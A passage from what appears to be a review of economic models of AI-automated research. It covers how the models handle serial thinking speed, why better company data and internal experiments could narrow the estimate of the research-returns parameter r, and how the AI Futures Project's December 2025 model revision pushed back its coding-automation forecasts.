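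None of these models fully accounts for serial speed. Most treat an AI that thinks ten times faster as equivalent to ten AIs, or give both the same λ penalty. This probably understates progress where thinking is the main delay. Most of the models also leave out Trammell's ceiling on the number of useful researchers, which could keep growth steady even when r is above 1.

### Data and structure

Better data could settle some of the disagreements. Leading AI companies know how much computing power they need to reach a given level of performance, how their research effort has grown and how much they spend on experiments, but they publish little of this. These figures would make it much easier to tell whether r is nearer 0.8 or 2.

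Other disagreements would remain even with perfect records, because past data can't show how useful a million copies would be, or how much a researcher far better than any person would learn from each experiment. In these cases, forecasters have to choose an equation before they can use the data, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the data do. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, its forecasts for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because of changes in the model rather than new evidence.

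Some apparent disagreements arise because the sources describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback is too weak at present, when people still do much of the research. Forethought thinks an explosion is plausible once AI does all of it. These views would conflict only if the return per point on the index stayed near 9% as AI took over the remaining work.

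Experiments inside AI companies could test some of the assumptions directly. A company could vary the number of chips that its human teams receive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the same kind of trial with teams of AI agents as a cheaper option. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.
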